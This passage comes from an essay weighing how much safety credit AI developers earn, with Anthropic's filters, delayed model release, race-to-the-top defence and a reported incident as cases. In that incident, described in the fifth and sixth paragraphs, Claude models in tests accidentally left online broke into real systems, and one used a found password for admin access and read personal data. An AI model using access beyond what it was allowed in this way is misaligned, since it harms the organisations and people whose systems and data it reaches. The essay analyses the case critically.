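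A developer can also deserve credit for rules for users, even though they don't change the model. The letter-writing system did an average of about 4 units of harm per letter when one letter in 100 was for a swindler, and half a unit of good when one in 1,000 was. If a developer achieves this reduction by requiring deployers to check who their customers are, it improves the average by about 4.5 units per letter. A rule that nobody enforces may change nothing. A sentence in the terms of use that forbids fraud will stop very few swindlers, so the developer deserves very little credit for it, even if it helps the developer legally.

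Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the developers' case in a 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy. Mowshowitz reprints the reply. Amodei listed things his company had done for safety at a commercial cost. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. It had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, and in the meantime offered them to selected partners to help secure the partners' software. He thought the delay probably lost Anthropic a good part of a several-month lead.

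Both measures probably prevented some harm, and the delay is a good example of credit for deployment. It could help without any change to the model because it changed who had access first. But a measure's cost is better evidence of a company's sincerity than of how much the measure improved safety. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected that making an AI Friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming time needed for the rest of the AI. If he had been right, very valuable safety work would have cost fairly little. Conversely, a very expensive filter would deserve little credit if it blocked honest biologists and missed a patient terrorist.

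Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business. His broader defence was a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows how to build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the whole industry. Whether that earns credit depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Anthropic's work adds 2 units of risk to the world. If a more careless company would otherwise have taken its place and added 5, Anthropic has reduced the risk by 3. If nobody would have taken its place, or if Anthropic's presence adds another 4 units by making its rivals hurry, it has done harm, however well it trains its models. Nobody can observe the alternative, so people who agree about everything Anthropic has done can still disagree about whether it deserves credit.

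Accidents test whether a developer is consistent about this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026), an outside partner made the error. In one case, an early model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed system settings and read someone's personal information.

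Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The letter was partly right. A model that believes it is in a simulation doesn't know that its actions have real effects, much as a model that writes a phishing email may not know how the email will be used. Anthropic's investigation also found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks. But the same configuration error would have done no damage if the models had stopped to check whether the systems they were entering were real. A company that takes credit when its model behaves well in a good setting can't blame only the setting when things go wrong.

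Anthropic's response is easier to judge. It first searched about 141,000 test records and found three of the incidents. When it discovered that it had missed some records, it found the fourth, widened the search to about 481 million records, and found nothing else as serious. It told the affected organisations and published what had happened. This didn't undo the break-ins, but it gave other developers a reason to check whether their own test machines were offline. If those checks prevent any break-ins, Anthropic will deserve part of the credit.
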